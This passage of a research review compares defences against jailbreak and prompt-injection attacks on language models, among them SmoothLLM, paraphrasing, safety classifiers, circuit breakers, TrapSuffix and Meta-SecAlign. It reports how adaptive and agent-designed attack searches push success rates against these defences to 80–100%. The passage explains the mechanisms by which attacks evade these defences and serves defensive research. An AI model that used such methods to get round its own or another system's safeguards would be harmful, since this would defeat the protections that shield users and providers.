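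If each altered copy has a 20% chance of producing a harmful answer, a majority of three copies does so 10% of the time and a majority of nine only 2%. Voting helps an attack that usually survives the changes. If each copy succeeds 70% of the time, a majority of nine succeeds 90%. The defence therefore works best against attacks that depend on exact characters. It kept GCG's success rate below 1%, but only halved that of PAIR's fluent prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4.

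Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to attack an approximation of the defence, but the new suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. The defence needs more computation, since ten copies need ten responses, and it makes answers less accurate. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

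Paraphrasing has a larger effect. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as without an adversarial suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10%. An attacker with the paraphrasing model's weights can get around the defence. In one white-box test, the researchers found an input that made a paraphrasing model repeat a ten-token adversarial sequence exactly.

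In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared several filters on 100 JailbreakBench requests. Two of these, Llama Guard and WildGuard, are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. In these tests, they checked the prompt before the attacked model answered.

| Attacked model and attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
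| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | 28% | 4% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN | 61% | 61% | 60% | 38% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 7% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN | 29% | 29% | 7% | 23% | 4% |
| Vicuna-13B, GCG | 71% | 9% | 2% | 25% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN | 49% | 49% | 46% | 33% | 0% |
| Average added delay | – | 0.09 s | 38.8 s | 0.4 s | 2.3 s |

The perplexity filter stopped none of AutoDAN's readable prompts. WildGuard stopped nearly everything, but neither attack is designed to evade a classifier, so these figures don't show how well WildGuard would resist an attack that is.

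### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training computes attacks while the model is learning and trains it to refuse them. This is slow for language models because each GCG attack can take hours. Jain and colleagues tried a faster version that used harmful prompts written by people, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, resisted GCG but not PAIR or TAP. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that it also scored 6.00 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.60 for an ordinary Mistral chat model. When they wrote the opening of a harmful answer for R2D2, it continued with harmful content 46.9% of the time. The training had apparently taught it to avoid starting such answers more than to stop once it had begun.

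Circuit breakers are meant to make a model that starts a harmful answer drift into a refusal or nonsense. During training, one loss term lowers the cosine similarity between the model's original and new activations on harmful text towards zero. For example, if the original activation is (1, 0), a new activation of (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.71, while (0, 1) has a similarity of 0. A second loss term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

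Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that circuit-breaker training lowered GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral 7B. The Mistral model continued a prewritten harmful opening 4.9% of the time, down from 95.0%. Llama 3 refused 6.2% of ordinary user requests, up from 2.2%, and its conversation score barely changed.

That score missed a major drawback. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 with circuit breakers gave garbled answers to 77% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A count of refusals would not include these answers.

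AnchorRep is a defence meant to stop adversarial suffixes from working on requests or models other than those they were optimised for. It trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, unchanged model called the anchor. Further loss terms move the representations of harmful prompts towards the refusal direction and preserve ordinary answers. The training uses 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial sequences. On Mistral 7B, its developers found that the success rate of suffixes optimised for one request and tried on others fell from 51.3% to 1.8%. For suffixes optimised on other models, it fell from 36% to about 1%. None of the five defended models garbled its answers to harmless requests, but three of them wrongly refused more of these requests, by 4 to 6 percentage points.

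These results do not confirm that similar representations cause transfer, because transfer to Mistral still fell to 0% when Wertheizer and colleagues removed the term that separates the two models. Wrong refusals rose by 32 percentage points, so the remaining terms probably stopped the attacks by making the model refuse much more. The separation term may therefore matter mainly for keeping the defended model usable. In undefended models, similarity correlated positively with transfer within a family (0.91) but negatively with transfer between families (−0.34).

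AnchorRep gave weaker protection against direct attacks. GCG's success rate fell by 36 percentage points on Mistral but did not change on Llama 3. Some defended models gave fluent answers with no usable content, and a manual check excluded these answers from the successes. The comparison with undefended models is fair only if their answers went through the same check.

TrapSuffix is designed to mislead the attacker's search. Du and colleagues chose 100 rare tokens as traps and trained the model so that adding one to a suffix appears to lower the loss but rarely produces a harmful answer. The training also makes the gradient favour traps over other tokens. If an attack succeeds, its suffix often contains a trap that the model's provider can detect.

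The paper unusually counts a jailbreak that contains a trap as a success for the defence, which lowers the reported success rate of the attacks. Across five attacks, three models and 100 requests, there were 124 jailbreaks, 109 of which contained a trap. The success rate is about 8% if all of them count and 1% if only those without a trap do, compared with 53% without the defence. The abstract gives a figure below 0.01%, apparently a misreading of the table's 0.01, which means 1%. Yang and colleagues' attack with a loosened target produced 91 of the jailbreaks, but its reported success rate is 0% because all 91 contained traps.

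Tracing helps a provider that can block a marked prompt before answering, but not once someone runs the model on their own computer. The training also lowered Vicuna's score on a general knowledge test from 54.6% to 50.4%, though Qwen and Llama 3 lost less than 2 points.

### When a low rate reflects a failed search

A search can fail even when a working sequence exists, for instance because the gradient is misleading. GCG stalls if a defence fills its shortlist with tokens that only appear to lower the loss, like "gull" in the earlier toy case.

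Du and colleagues tested this possibility by letting GCG avoid all the traps. It failed on all 25 requests, even in longer searches. With so few requests, the true success rate could be as high as 11%, and the search still relied on the defended model's gradients. Better evidence is that suffixes optimised on the undefended models, where the gradients are normal, also failed on the defended versions. The training therefore seems to have changed more than the gradients.

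A search can also be too short or poorly designed. Zou, Phan and colleagues tested circuit breakers on Llama 3 with an attack that optimises continuous vectors instead of tokens, and it succeeded 9.6% of the time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate after a few simple changes to this kind of attack. A chatbot's users can't enter such vectors, so this doesn't prove that a text suffix would work. But Geisler and colleagues later reached 48% with text by using better openings and rewarding harmful responses.

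Many evaluations use a fixed attack, such as a published list of prompts or GCG with its usual settings. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the search to suit the defence, as Jain and colleagues did when they added perplexity to the loss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The success rate exceeded 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences.

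### The case of Meta-SecAlign

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the measured success rate can depend on the search for adversarial tokens. The researchers trained models to resist prompt injection by separating the user's instructions from untrusted material such as web pages. In one training example, the user asks for a recipe for a dish, and the untrusted text contains "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The training makes the model more likely to give the recipe and less likely to answer the question about yoga.

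An earlier version of the defence always put the planted instruction at the end of the text. Models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own. Chen and colleagues therefore put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. This raised the 70-billion-parameter model's success on ordinary tool-using tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. Across eight tests of usefulness, the finished model scored at most 2.7 percentage points below the undefended one.

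The defence lowered the success rate of fixed injections from 95.7% to 0.5% on one benchmark. When the same researchers ran GCG directly on the models, the defence lowered the success rate only from 98.1% to 47.1%. They acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still work.

*Claudini* tested the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model with stronger search algorithms on 50 harmless instructions. An attack succeeded if the model output only the word "Hacked" instead of following the instruction. With 20 adversarial tokens and a fixed compute budget, the best earlier algorithm succeeded on 82% of the instructions after tuning, and the best agent-designed algorithms succeeded on 100%. The agents had developed these algorithms without using Meta-SecAlign.

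The attacks that reached 82% and 100% used the same instructions and budget, so the improvement comes from the search. The 47.1% rate comes from a separate evaluation and is less directly comparable. All three rates are for the same defended model, and someone who saw only the lowest could have concluded that the defence blocks about half of all white-box attacks. The 100% rate means that a working suffix existed for every instruction tested. But forcing one word is easier than making an agent carry out a harmful task with several steps, so the result doesn't show how often attacks of that second kind would succeed.

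*Claudini* also reports that agent-designed algorithms raised the white-box success rate against an open safety classifier from under 50% to as much as 80%.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can reply that these attackers have advantages they would lack against a commercial system. Jain and colleagues call white-box robustness an "aspirational goal" and argue for testing against attackers who can't see the weights of the model or its filters. Someone who has a model's weights can often remove its safety training by fine-tuning, so they don't need a suffix. Jain and colleagues also propose limiting the attacker's computation, because a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs is useful even if it can't stop every attack. The algorithms in *Claudini* need gradients, so attackers can't run them directly on a model with private weights.

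Several defences together can stop more attacks than any one of them alone. Suppose 20% of adversarial prompts pass a filter and 10% overcome the model's refusals. If the two outcomes are independent, only 2% do both. But if every prompt that overcomes the refusals also passes the filter, the combined rate is 10% and the filter adds no protection. An adaptive attacker looks for such prompts, so multiplying separately measured rates can overstate a system's safety. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks but not a solution by themselves.

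Limits on queries reduce the benefit of repeated tries. A sequence that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of working at least once in five independent tries. A provider that suspends accounts after a few blocked prompts could keep most attackers' chances near 5%, unless they can easily open new accounts.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives this reply some support because the tests included the models' safeguards. But the transfer attacks IRIS and SALSA both succeeded against older commercial models, so private weights are not a complete defence.

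A white-box success rate is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast of misuse. For a commercial system, the more relevant test is an adaptive attack on the whole system with a realistic number of queries. But attackers normally have white-box access to an open-weight model such as Meta-SecAlign, and they can search for adversarial sequences without facing a provider's filters or query limits. They could then use a sequence they find against any agent that runs the same model.
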